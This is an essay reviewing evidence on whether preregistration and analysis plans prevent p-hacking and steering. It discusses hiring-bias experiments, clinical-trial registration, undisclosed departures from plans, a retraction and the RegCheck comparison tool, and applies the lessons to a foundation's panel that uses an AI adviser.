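| Refusals and evasive answers | Ask again, or let the answer stand (2) | No |
| Combining the votes | Median, mean, or mean without the highest and lowest votes (3) | Yes |

Without a plan, the trustees could choose among 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 1,080 procedures. The plan leaves at most four, because it leaves open two options for memory and two for evasive answers. One more sentence on each would settle them. The count of 1,080 is conservative, because the table reduces the 479,001,600 possible orders of twelve arguments to three and omits whatever the members type to the adviser, which nobody could list in advance.

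The number of procedures doesn't show how much the choice among them matters. All 1,080 might lead to nearly the same percentage, or a single choice might account for most of the spread. The trustees could test part of this by asking the adviser for a recommendation under each of its 360 possible setups, leaving aside the three ways of combining votes. Vaccaro estimates that running one more configuration of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. She also suggests that researchers preregister the whole set of configurations along with a rule for combining the results. The foundation could do this with its adviser but not with its panel, whose members can't forget the arguments they have read and start again.

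At such low cost, a trustee could try all 360 versions at home and propose the one she likes, unless the plan requires her to disclose her trial runs. Horton and colleagues (2023), whose objection Vaccaro discusses, doubt that preregistration has much point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a result. Both are partly right, because low cost makes the search easier but also lets a suspicious colleague run the other 359 versions, if she knows to do so.

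Randomizing the order of the arguments stops anyone from choosing it, but doesn't guarantee balance. Each of the nine members has an even chance of starting with an argument for animals, so the probability that at least seven start on the same side is 2 × (36 + 9 + 1)/512, or about 18%. If first arguments carry extra weight, such a panel would lean one way by chance. The plan could avoid most of this imbalance by pairing members and giving one the reverse of the other's order.

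### Committing to hiring criteria

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) tested commitment directly. In their experiments, people assessed a man or a woman for a stereotypically male job, such as police chief, or a stereotypically female one. Participants changed their view of what the job required to match whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred sex happened to have, rather than seeing the male and female applicants as having different strengths.

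In the third experiment, some of the 117 participants rated the importance of the criteria before they learned the applicant's sex. Men who did this did not favour the male applicant, whereas men who rated the criteria afterwards did. This is the closest experimental parallel to a reflection plan, because participants were still free to decide what makes a good police chief, but had to do so without a particular person in mind.

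The small sample weakens this evidence. If the 117 participants were split evenly across the four combinations of timing and applicant's sex, each group had about 29 people, and fewer when only the men are counted. A comparison between two groups of 29 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of experiment.

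*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger study using materials from the first of the 2005 experiments and from a related 2007 paper. Uhlmann co-wrote it, so he was helping to test his own finding. The original bias did not appear. Men slightly favoured the female applicant, by 0.128 standard deviations, and women showed no consistent preference. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria people endorsed. Participants who considered themselves especially objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women, the opposite of the original result.

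Of the 194 scientists who forecast the result, 184 wrongly expected the men to favour the male applicant. Tierney and colleagues suggest that attitudes may have changed in the 15 years since the original experiments, or that participants have learned what such studies are about and try not to look sexist. People who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women, which supports the second explanation. The original finding may also have been a false positive.

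They did not repeat the commitment experiment, so nobody has shown that the remedy fails. But the evidence for it depends on the original bias having been real. If the men in the 2005 experiment showed a bias only by chance, the men who committed first had no bias to correct, and their even-handed ratings would be expected anyway. If the bias was real and has since faded or reversed, commitment may still work against any bias that has replaced it. The forecasts also show that even experts can be wrong about the direction of a bias, which gives the foundation a reason not to design its safeguards around one expected bias.

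*Can rubrics combat gender bias in faculty hiring?* (Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues, 2022) points to a further limit in a real workplace. The study followed a university engineering department that agreed on six criteria and scored 62 shortlisted candidates on each, from 0 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Blair-Loy and colleagues knew of only one earlier study, Uhlmann and Cohen's, showing that agreeing on criteria in advance reduces bias.

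Women scored an average of 0.36 points lower for research productivity than men with the same number of articles and the same seniority. The gap was 0.29 points when Blair-Loy and colleagues used a citation-based measure instead of the number of articles. These measures don't capture everything a fair reader would notice about someone's research. Still, the gap suggests that bias can enter when people apply criteria they have already agreed on. The professors knew each candidate's sex when they gave their scores, whereas Uhlmann and Cohen's participants rated the criteria without knowing it.

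The department did hire more women while it used the scores, three of nine new professors compared with one of nine in the previous eight years. Blair-Loy and colleagues don't credit the scoring alone, because other things may have changed. They think the meetings may have helped, since each began with a neutral reading of all the scores and comments, before any senior professor could set the tone. They recommend including at least one criterion that someone can check against an independent measure. The foundation could include a factual item, such as the number of animals a grant would affect. If members who favour health consistently underestimate that number, the foundation would have reason to re-examine their scores on the criteria that are harder to check.

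### Committing to standards of evidence

In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) used a larger experiment to test whether committing to an evaluation of new studies before seeing their results would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it fits what one already believes. The experiment, the last in a series, had 1,514 adult participants and concerned whether young children develop better in home care or in day care. Tierney and colleagues describe the procedure.

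The participants read about studies that used two methods. In random assignment, chance decides which children receive which kind of care. In statistical matching, researchers compare children whose circumstances are similar. Some participants said which method they considered more valid before they learned the studies' results, and the others said so afterward.

Participants who had not committed to standards first rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had committed, prior beliefs were no longer related to how they evaluated the evidence. They also changed their beliefs more in response to the studies. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports a similar benefit in political disputes from having people evaluate evidence blind.

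Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed Ebersole's data to separate what people believed from what they wanted to be true. They looked at parents who thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. If wishes drove their judgment, they should have favoured the studies that supported day care, as Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross found in a smaller 2011 experiment. Instead, they favoured the studies that fitted their beliefs. Because wishes didn't distort their judgment, the experiment can't show whether committing to standards first would have removed such a distortion.

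A trustee may be in the position of those parents. She might suspect that the case for animals is strong but hope that it is wrong, because she has spent years building clinics. Ebersole's result gives some reason to think that commitment would stop her existing beliefs from colouring her assessment of new evidence, but it is not evidence about whether commitment would also stop her hope from doing so. Tierney and colleagues add that judging new evidence in the light of earlier beliefs can be rational, so some of the influence that commitment removed may not have been a mistake.

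In Ebersole's earlier experiments, participants estimated their scores on a difficult anagram task either before or after doing it. Those who estimated beforehand missed their actual scores by more, and then revised their opinion of their verbal ability more. Further experiments indicated that they revised it more because the gap between estimate and result was larger, not because the others misremembered their initial opinion of their ability. These results suggest that, although the foundation's plan contains no hypothesis, each member could also write down the vote she expects to cast at the end. A member who moved from 10% to 25% would then find it harder to believe that she had held roughly that view all along.

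### How closely moral standards resemble these

Experimenters can detect bias in hiring by changing only the applicant's sex. If the ratings change, they are biased, since nearly everyone agrees that sex is irrelevant to the job. The foundation could run a similar test by describing the same pain first in a child and then in a hen. If its members gave the pain different weights, that wouldn't prove they were biased, because they disagree about whether species is relevant. This kind of test exposes a moral bias only when people already agree that the changed feature shouldn't matter, as they do about the order of cases or the labels on two options.

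Commitment in these experiments also relied on participants not knowing whom their standards would favour. They could rate the importance of formal education for a police chief without knowing whether that would help a man or a woman, because the experimenters could assign the education to either. With moral principles, people can often tell in advance which side will benefit. Every trustee knows that counting all suffering equally will move money toward animals, since farm animals greatly outnumber the people the foundation could help. Even a trustee who commits to the principle or rejects it before the panel meets therefore knows roughly what result it would produce.

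People may also feel less bound by a commitment when the question is moral. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people can notice moral concerns influencing their beliefs and still approve of reasoning that way. Someone who learned that they had judged a day-care study by its result would probably be embarrassed, but a trustee who raised her standard of proof because an argument threatened funding for sick children might defend doing so. Whether such a shift is always an error is disputed.

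Some parts of the foundation's question closely resemble Ebersole's experiment. How much pain hens feel and how many children a clinic saves are matters of fact, and the trustees could decide how to judge studies of them before reading the results. For example, they could settle whether a hen's willingness to give up food for a painkiller is better evidence of pain than the structure of her brain. For most trustees this would be a real commitment, because they wouldn't know which kind of evidence would favour their side.

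## Writing the analysis plan down first: what it prevents

Ebersole's participants committed to a single standard for judging a study's method, while a researcher who writes an analysis plan tries to commit to every choice that could change her result. If she has no choices left once she sees the data, her false-positive rate is the 5% she reports, whatever she hopes to find.

A dated plan can also be useful when the researcher doesn't follow it, because other people can compare it with her article. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a psychology article whose abstract called the study "pre-registered". There was a plan, but the statistical evidence in the article did not come from it, and the article did not disclose this. Readers could work this out because the plan was public.

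That safeguard depends on someone checking the plan, and on the plan being clear enough for a reader to tell whether the researcher followed it. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, surveyed 519 researchers, and 70% said they check preregistration documents at least some of the time when they review an article.

### What an ideal plan contains

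In *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016) list 34 choices that a researcher can exploit. To prevent this, they argue, a plan should be specific, precise and exhaustive. It should describe every step from the hypothesis to the final report in detail, allow only one way to carry out each step, and rule out any further steps. To rule out further steps, they recommend using the word "only", as in "we will test only Hypothesis A".

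A vague preregistration entry can look adequate. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, give the example "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale". The scale is a standard questionnaire of ten statements, but the entry doesn't specify how to turn the answers into a score. A researcher could use all ten statements or drop one that fits poorly with the rest, which gives her 11 ways to calculate the score. If she can also treat skipped answers in three ways, she has 33.

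A precise version of the plan might read: "Participants will rate all ten statements from 1 to 4. We will reverse the ratings of the five negative statements and average the ten. We will exclude anyone who skips a statement. We will use only this score as our measure of self-esteem." This plan allows only one score, and a reader can check whether the article used it.

The design of a study creates choices too. Wicherts and colleagues point out that an experiment with three conditions allows seven comparisons: all three at once, any two of them (three ways), or two merged and compared with the third (three more). A researcher who plans only to "compare the conditions" can still choose any of the seven.

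The demand for exhaustiveness is the most debatable. Bakker and colleagues accept that readers could reasonably take any plan to exclude whatever it doesn't mention. But if a plan doesn't mention extreme values, readers can't tell whether the researcher intends to keep them all or to decide when she sees them, and she may not know herself.

### How complete real plans are

Bakker and colleagues scored 105 plans filed on OSF against 29 of the 34 choices. For each choice, a plan scored 0 if it didn't restrict the choice, 1 if it restricted it partly, 2 if it was specific and precise, and 3 if it also ruled out alternatives. 53 plans used a loose form with little guidance. The other 52 used a structured form with 26 questions, which researchers filled in for a competition with $1,000 prizes.

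The median score was 0.57 on the loose form and 0.81 on the structured one, and the best plan scored 1.47. Strict marking explains some of the low scores, since few people think to write "only". But 85% of the loose plans and 58% of the structured ones scored 0 on extreme values, where a simple rule for handling them would have earned a 2. The two people who coded each plan agreed for just 14% of plans on how many hypotheses there were.

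Researchers tended to specify the details that their form had questions about. The structured form has a question about the criteria for drawing conclusions, such as the cut-off for significance, and only 2% of the structured plans scored 0 on these criteria, compared with 85% of the loose plans. Neither form had a question about which software the researcher would use, and at least 90% of the plans in each group scored 0 on that.

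The form may not explain the whole difference. The competition's organizers checked each entry for completeness, and the $1,000 prize may have led entrants to write more carefully. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, found a similar flaw in a comparison of OSF and AsPredicted forms. Most of the OSF plans in that comparison had been selected for how informative they were, which was what the comparison measured.

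### Heart trials before and after 2000

If plans prevent p-hacking, researchers who file them should report fewer positive results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main thing the treatment was meant to change, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

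Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments, which are harder to beat than a placebo, but about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. Unpublished failures might have distorted the earlier figures, but researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Drug companies might have lost influence, but they helped fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials. Fewer promising drugs were reaching the market, though nearly all of these trials tested previously studied treatments.

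Kaplan and Irvin say their data cannot show that registration caused the decline. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for new treatments to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running its trials.

Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the trial researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, the success rate might have stayed close to its old level.

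Some of the later trials may have been registered when they were already well under way. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before publication, and by their dates 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000. The researchers could still have been ignorant of the results when they registered, since large drug trials usually conceal who is getting which treatment until the end. But in that case, registration was not the only safeguard against fitting the analysis to the results.

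Other research on compulsory registration has mixed results. One unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys found that p-values near the significance cut-off followed the same pattern before and after medical journals began to require registration. Another, by Oostrom, found that registration requirements reduced the tendency of drug trials to favour their sponsors.

### Registering a study without a plan

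The American Economic Association's registry lets researchers register a study with only minimal information and no analysis plan. About half of those who register include a plan, and nobody checks its quality. Because the plan is optional, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could examine registration and planning separately in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*

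One study covered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

Their main method looks for a jump in the number of results at the cutoff for significance at the 5% level, where the estimate is 1.96 times its standard error. That cutoff is a convention, so without manipulation or selective publication, results should fall just below it about as often as just above it. If there are many more between 1.96 and 2.06 than between 1.86 and 1.96, researchers have probably adjusted some analyses to reach significance, or journals have rejected results that fell short.

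Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that registration by itself reduced this kind of excess. Articles with an analysis plan showed less of it around the 5% threshold, as did preregistered articles that explained how the researchers had chosen their sample size.

The method can't distinguish p-hacking from selective publication, and it misses any p-hacking that carries a result well past the threshold. Brodeur and colleagues also counted a trial as preregistered if researchers registered it before it ended. Only 29 articles would have qualified if the study had required registration before the trial began. They found little p-hacking in these trials, which leaves less for a plan to prevent. They also warn that plans might stop being a sign of good research if journals made them compulsory, because people who now register without a plan might write a poor one.

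Economists may still be giving credit for registration alone. Economists in Imai's survey considered significant results more credible when the test was preregistered, but disagreed about how comprehensive a preregistration should be.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

Psychologists generally expect a preregistration to include an analysis plan, so Brodeur's evidence suggests that preregistration should make a difference in psychology. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, tested this on 193 preregistered studies that had won a prize or a badge for preregistering. They paired each one with a non-preregistered study from the same year that cited many of the same sources.

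*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, presented at a 2025 congress, concluded that preregistration "did not appear to prevent P hacking". In the preregistered studies, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in the others. The average effect was smaller in the preregistered studies, a correlation of 0.29 against 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and 55% of them justified the sample size with a power calculation, compared with 23% of the others.

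Wiseman and Watt compared confirmatory parapsychology studies on the Edinburgh registry with unregistered studies from the same journals. Researchers found support for 16 of 100 registered hypotheses and 95 of 204 unregistered ones (46.6%). Among registered experiments, 33% supported at least one hypothesis, compared with 63% of unregistered experiments.

Wiseman and Watt think scrutiny explains the disagreement. On a large general registry, nobody checks whether a plan is any good, whereas the Edinburgh administrators have asked for changes to almost every plan they received. This fits what Brodeur and colleagues found about detailed plans, but other explanations are possible.

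The parapsychology comparison does not isolate the effect of p-hacking. The registered group included results that researchers had posted on the registry but not published in a journal, while the unregistered group contained only published articles. If researchers or journals prefer positive findings, the published group would have more of them even if nobody had p-hacked. The registered group is also incomplete, since eight of its 53 studies had not yet returned results and five had been discontinued.

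The fields also differ in how much p-hacking could change the share of positive results. Suppose an honest study detects a real effect 80% of the time, and p-hacking raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 30%. In a field where no effect is real, as sceptics believe of parapsychology, p-hacking raises the share of positive results by 25 percentage points. In a field where 80% of hypotheses are true, it raises the share by 5 points, from 65% to 70%. Plans that prevented p-hacking equally well in both fields would therefore seem to matter far more in the first.

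Van den Akker's comparison was too imprecise to detect a difference of five points. Its 99% confidence interval was consistent with a rate anywhere from about 55% to 79% in the preregistered studies, compared with 68% in the others. For preregistered studies, the team counted results that matched a planned hypothesis, but for the others they counted nearly everything in the results section. They believe that including these less central results lowered the rate for unregistered studies, which could have hidden a real difference.

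Earlier research on psychology mostly found fewer positive results in preregistered studies. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* (Pick, Takola and colleagues) points out that this research mixed ordinary preregistrations with Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Registered Reports may account for much of the difference, though perhaps not all. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found an average effect of 0.18 in 16 Registered Reports and 0.22 in 73 other preregistered studies, so the ordinary preregistrations had small effects too.

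Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who thinks it is too early to test whether preregistration reduces bias while many plans are vague and many researchers depart from them. Lakens may be right about what a good plan could achieve. But the results so far are relevant to anyone deciding whether to require preregistration, because they will get plans of the quality researchers actually write.

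### Why volunteers can't settle the question

Most of these studies compare people who chose to preregister with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that those who preregister may be more junior or more conscientious.

Suppose preregistration has no effect, and careful researchers get positive results in 50% of their studies while careless ones get them in 70%. If 80% of the people who preregister are careful, but only 30% of the others are, then 54% of preregistered studies and 64% of unregistered ones will have positive results. The ten-point difference would look like a benefit of preregistration, but it would come entirely from who chose to preregister.

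The error can also make preregistration look less effective than it is. Researchers might preregister mainly when a pilot study has already convinced them that an effect is real. Their preregistered studies would then have many positive results, and the plans could look useless even if they had prevented a good deal of p-hacking.

Researchers who choose to preregister may differ in character or confidence from those who don't. Matching studies by topic and year, as van den Akker and colleagues did, doesn't remove these differences, and neither does adjusting for researchers' experience and university, as Brodeur and colleagues did in some of their tests. Before-and-after comparisons such as Kaplan and Irvin's avoid this problem because everyone had to register, but anything else that changed around the same time could be the cause. The cleanest test would be to find researchers who are willing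 to work either way and randomly assign some of them to write a plan.

### Plans that include code

Even a careful description in words can leave several analyses open. Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, argues that this is true of very simple statistics, such as the correlation between two measures. Suppose a researcher writes that she will "correlate self-esteem with income". She could use the incomes themselves, or use their ranks to reduce the influence of a few very rich people. She could use income before or after tax. If some people didn't report their income, she could leave them out or estimate it from their other answers. Together, these choices allow eight different correlations, all of which fit her sentence.

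Wicherts and colleagues recommend writing the analysis code beforehand and running it once on the finished data. Writing code forces a researcher to choose how to analyze the data, because a computer can't run an instruction that leaves the choice open. Details she never thought about, such as how her software treats a blank answer, also stay the same whatever the results.

Writing code first has another advantage that has little to do with p-hacking. *Why I like preregistration* (2025), also on Gelman's blog, describes inventing a world in which the effect under study exists, then testing the analysis on fake data from that world. In the memory study, a researcher might invent 60 people who recall 10% less under high load and see how often her test detects the difference. If it usually fails, she can recruit more people or find a better measure before running the study.

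Filing the analysis code in advance doesn't remove every choice. Before the answers reach the computer, someone may have to decide whether a participant understood the instructions. The real data may contain something the code can't handle, such as a participant who took part twice, and the researcher will then have to change the code after seeing the data. The code may also contain a mistake, and running it as filed will carry that mistake into the results. But other people can find the mistake, and they can compare the code the researcher filed with the code she used, line by line.

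### What the foundation should write down

Suppose the foundation's trustees had written only that they would reflect honestly, hear both sides and follow the best arguments. Even if they were sincere, the statement would not exclude any of the 1,080 procedures counted earlier. It might do harm if outsiders trusted the result more because the trustees had "committed to a process in advance", as economists seem to trust registered studies more.

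The table compares entries that express good intentions with entries that would bind the trustees.

| Good intention | Binding entry | What the binding entry prevents |
|---|---|---|
| We will consult a leading AI model | The panel will use only this model, in this dated version, with these settings | Changing advisers after an unwelcome answer |
| The adviser will be neutral | The adviser will receive only the standing instructions printed here in full | Rewording the instructions between rounds |
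| We will stop when everyone has had time to think | The script ends the process after four rounds, or sooner if no vote moves by more than two points | Holding another round because the last vote disappointed someone |
| We will look for a fair compromise | The script takes the median of the final votes and applies the limits of 5% and 50% | Choosing between the median and the mean after seeing both |

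Fixing the model version matters because there will often be a respectable reason to change it. If a newer model comes out after the second round, a trustee who dislikes the way things are going can truthfully say that the new model is better. Under the binding entry, the panel would have to finish with the old model. The company that runs that model might withdraw it, so the plan should specify a replacement or require the process to stop.

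Printing the instructions in full lets someone outside the foundation give them to the same model and see what advice it produces. A language model can answer differently each time, but repeated runs would reveal a strong lean toward one cause. Members could still steer the adviser with their own questions, unless the script set the same questions for everyone.

The script could be short. It would draw the order of the arguments, send the instructions to the model, record the votes, apply the stopping rule and calculate the result. Trying it on invented votes would expose gaps in the plan, much as fake data do for an experiment. For instance, if a member misses the third vote, the script can't check whether she has moved by more than two points. If a member resigns, eight votes are left, and the median falls halfway between the middle two. With four votes for 10% and four for 40%, the foundation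 would give 25% to animals, which nobody had voted for.

Trying the voting rule on invented votes would also show the trustees what happens when the panel is split. Suppose four members want 10%, four want 40%, and the ninth wants something in between. The median is then whatever the ninth member chooses, while the mean can only vary between 23.3% and 26.7%. The trustees may be content to let one person decide, but they should find out that the median allows this before they know who that person is.

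People still have to judge whether the adviser has treated an argument fairly and whether a member has really considered it, but a script can stop those judgments from changing which model the panel uses, how many rounds it holds or how it counts the votes. The Edinburgh registry's experience suggests that the trustees should also have an outsider look for gaps before they file the plan, since the people who wrote a sentence usually know what they meant and may not notice a second reading.

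Any reduction in steering would be harder to measure than in science, because budget votes have no positive results and no threshold like 1.96 around which suspicious results would gather. But a group of foundations could run a randomized experiment, which research on preregistration has mostly lacked. Each foundation would privately record what its leaders hoped a panel would conclude, and a lottery would then decide which panels worked under a binding plan. If the panels without plans reached conclusions closer to their leaders' hopes, the plans would probably explain the difference.

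## Departures from the plan and who judges them

A plan can hold people accountable only if someone later compares it with what they did. In science, this is left to reviewers, editors and curious readers, and many of them don't do it. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. It also cites evidence from PLOS journals that very few editors and reviewers engage with registrations. Most economists in Imai's survey said they check, but some may do so only occasionally.

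### How often studies depart from their plans

*Psychological Science* was one of the first journals to award a badge to articles with a preregistration. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined all 23 articles that earned the badge from February 2015 to November 2017, along with their 38 plans. They had to exclude 11 plans, four because they could not establish which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing, most often the statistical analysis.

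Of the 27 remaining studies, two followed their plans in every respect that Claesen and colleagues checked. One departed from its plan, and its authors disclosed every departure. The other 24 each contained at least one departure that their authors had not fully disclosed, and in nine of these the authors had disclosed none of the departures. Most departures concerned three parts of the study.

| Part of the study | No departure | All departures disclosed | Some not disclosed |
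|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Some departures were tiny. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake and said so. Another excluded four people who had ignored the instructions, although its plan had no rule for this, and reported that including them changed nothing. When Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the authors, some authors explained that they had followed a reviewer's suggestion. Others had left out details they thought too routine to mention, such as removing duplicate entries from the same internet address. Claesen and colleagues did not measure how much the departures affected the results, and they do not treat the departures as evidence of p-hacking.

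Their method also favored vague plans. If a plan was compatible with several analyses, they recorded no departure whichever one the researchers reported. Similarly, a plan to test "a suitable sample" of children is compatible with any sample size, whereas testing 81 children departs from a plan to test exactly 80. A journal that ranked studies higher for having fewer departures would therefore reward vague plans.

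These researchers were among the first in psychology to preregister, so they might have been expected to improve. *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, a larger study by van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, compared 300 plans with the resulting articles, drawn from 40 journals and the years 2017 to 2020. Undisclosed departures were again frequent, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusions, and the articles did not become more consistent with their plans over time. Claesen and colleagues cite a smaller review of 20 gambling studies from the same years that did find improvement, though 65% of those studies contained undisclosed departures. They also cite a review of 93 plans in economics and political science, in which more than a third of the papers did not keep to the planned hypotheses and 18% tested unplanned ones, usually without disclosing this.

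In medicine, the best-known departure is outcome switching, where a trial's authors report different outcomes from the ones they registered. Claesen and colleagues cite several studies showing it is common. One is the COMPare project, in which Ben Goldacre and colleagues found 58 misreported trials and tried to correct the record as the articles came out. Switching can make a failed trial look like a success. Nearly half of the later heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's study had another significant result that their authors could have switched to.

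### A retraction over preregistration claims

In 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published an article by Protzko and colleagues on whether new findings in psychology hold up when other researchers repeat the work. Four laboratories each put forward four discoveries from pilot studies, then retested and replicated them. The article reported high replicability and attributed it to preregistration, large samples and open methods. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director co-wrote the article, presented it in *The reforms are working* as a sign that rigorous research is achievable even on complex social behaviour.

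Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, that the authors had not preregistered the analyses of replicability, although they claimed to have done so. The project had originally set out to study whether merely investigating an effect makes it weaker. According to *Of course it's preregistered. Just give me a sec* (2023), a post on Gelman's blog, the critics wrote to the authors to ask about the plan, and a week later the authors still could not say whether the analyses matched one.

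The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the article in September 2024. Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. The editors were concerned that the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test, and had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the article's title, despite saying they had. The editors were also concerned that the authors had chosen outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data" and reported both incompletely. Hullman, a computer scientist whom the journal asked to review the case, could find plans for only a handful of the pilot studies, although the article stated that every one had to be preregistered.

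Hill (2024) reports in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted* that the authors replied, "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors." They said they would correct the inaccuracies and submit a revised paper. In a comment on Hullman's post, one of the critics objected that this was not an embarrassing mistake, because the article had obscured the project's original purpose. The critic also said that the editors were open to a new paper but had not invited a revision.

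The retraction removes a study that seemed to show that preregistration improves replicability, though it doesn't show that preregistration fails to do so. It also shows that a public record achieves little by itself. Anyone could read the project's files, and two reviewers, Tal Yarkoni and Malte Elson, had complained about missing information on the pilots before the article appeared. But the journal acted only after outsiders had worked through the files and published what they found. Gelman, commenting on Hullman's post, pointed out that a great many published papers have similar faults and that retracting them all would take too much work.

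### When a departure improves a study

Daniël Lakens argues in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that departures can make a study better as well as worse. He asks how each one affects the validity of the researcher's conclusion and the severity of her test. A claim has passed a severe test, in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, if it would very probably have failed had it been false. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on a blog about error statistics, agrees that preregistration needs a justification of this kind. If a plan is valuable because it makes a test more severe, following it has no merit when doing so makes the test less severe.

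Lakens lists five situations in which a researcher may need to depart from her plan. In the imaginary memory study, they could look like this:

- an unforeseen event, such as a fire alarm during a session;
- an error in the plan, such as a cut-off for reaction times in seconds that should have been in milliseconds;
- missing information, such as the lack of any rule for someone who takes part twice;
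- a violated assumption, such as scores that vary much more in one group than the planned test allows;
- a false auxiliary hypothesis, meaning a background belief the study relies on. Participants might remember the crowded display as a single pattern, so that it was never the heavier load.

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, objects that permitting such departures undoes the benefit of the plan, though he accepts that a plan helps if researchers keep to it. In his example, repeated in the published version (Rubin, 2025), a researcher preregisters three tests and reports only the significant one. Readers who look up the plan can see that her chance of a false positive was 14%, not the 5% she reported. But if she may also change her tests whenever the data give her a good reason, readers can no longer count the tests.

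Both writers discuss a researcher who planned to use Student's t-test, a standard way of comparing two averages. Suppose 20 people see crowded displays and 40 see simple ones. Student's test assumes that scores vary equally in the two groups. If the standard deviation is twice as large in the smaller group, the test produces false positives about 11% of the time. Welch's t-test doesn't make that assumption, and its false positive rate stays close to 5%. A researcher who notices the difference in spread and switches to Welch's test makes her test more severe, as Lakens would expect.

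Rubin, following Gelman and Loken, asks what the researcher would have done with other samples. If the spreads had been equal, she would have kept Student's test, and another sample might have given her a good reason to use a third test. Nobody can calculate her procedure's false-positive rate, because nobody knows how many tests it includes. Rubin concludes that the researcher's preregistration gives readers no clearer view of the test's severity than they would have had without it.

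Adding numbers to the example shows why her unseen choices matter. If the smaller group varies twice as much, a result with p = 0.03 on Student's test has p of about 0.08 on Welch's. If the larger group varies twice as much, 0.08 becomes about 0.03. Welch's test is the better choice in both cases. But a researcher who hopes for an effect is more likely to examine the spread after getting 0.08 than after 0.03. If she looks for problems only after disappointing results, she will produce extra false positives even though she has a sound reason for every switch.

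Still, Rubin's conclusion goes too far. A plan lets readers see that she switched, which they might otherwise never learn, and ask for both results. If they see 0.08 beside 0.03, they know that her conclusion depends on the switch. Lakens similarly proposes that other researchers consider what other analyses she could have defended and what those would have shown. Rubin answers, correctly, that such comparisons can't restore a known error rate. She could have avoided the problem by planning to use Welch's test from the start.

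### Checking by machine

Comparing a registered plan with the resulting paper is slow. RegCheck, a free tool developed by Malte Elson and others, is meant to speed this up by using a language model to make the comparison.

A user uploads the paper and either uploads the registration or links to it on a registry. She then chooses items to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome, from a standard list for her field, or writes her own definitions. The software cuts both documents into short overlapping passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It uses these numbers, along with a keyword search, to find the passages most relevant to each item. A language model then summarizes the passages and gives one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. By default it judges each item separately, so that a mistake about the hypotheses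 does not affect its verdict on the statistics. Every verdict comes with word-for-word quotations, which the user can click to see in context.

Cummins and colleagues illustrate RegCheck's output with an invented diabetes trial. Of the 11 items compared, five match, three are deviations and three have insufficient evidence. The trial's researchers had registered the average change in blood sugar as their primary outcome but reported the share of patients who got below a target. They had also raised the kidney-function cut-off for excluding patients from 30 to 45 and stopped recruiting early, with 212 people instead of 300. RegCheck marks the early stop as a deviation even though the researchers disclosed it, and leaves the user to decide whether it matters. One of the items with insufficient evidence is a registered secondary outcome that RegCheck cannot find in the manuscript, so the user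 has to check whether the researchers dropped it or reported it in a supplement.

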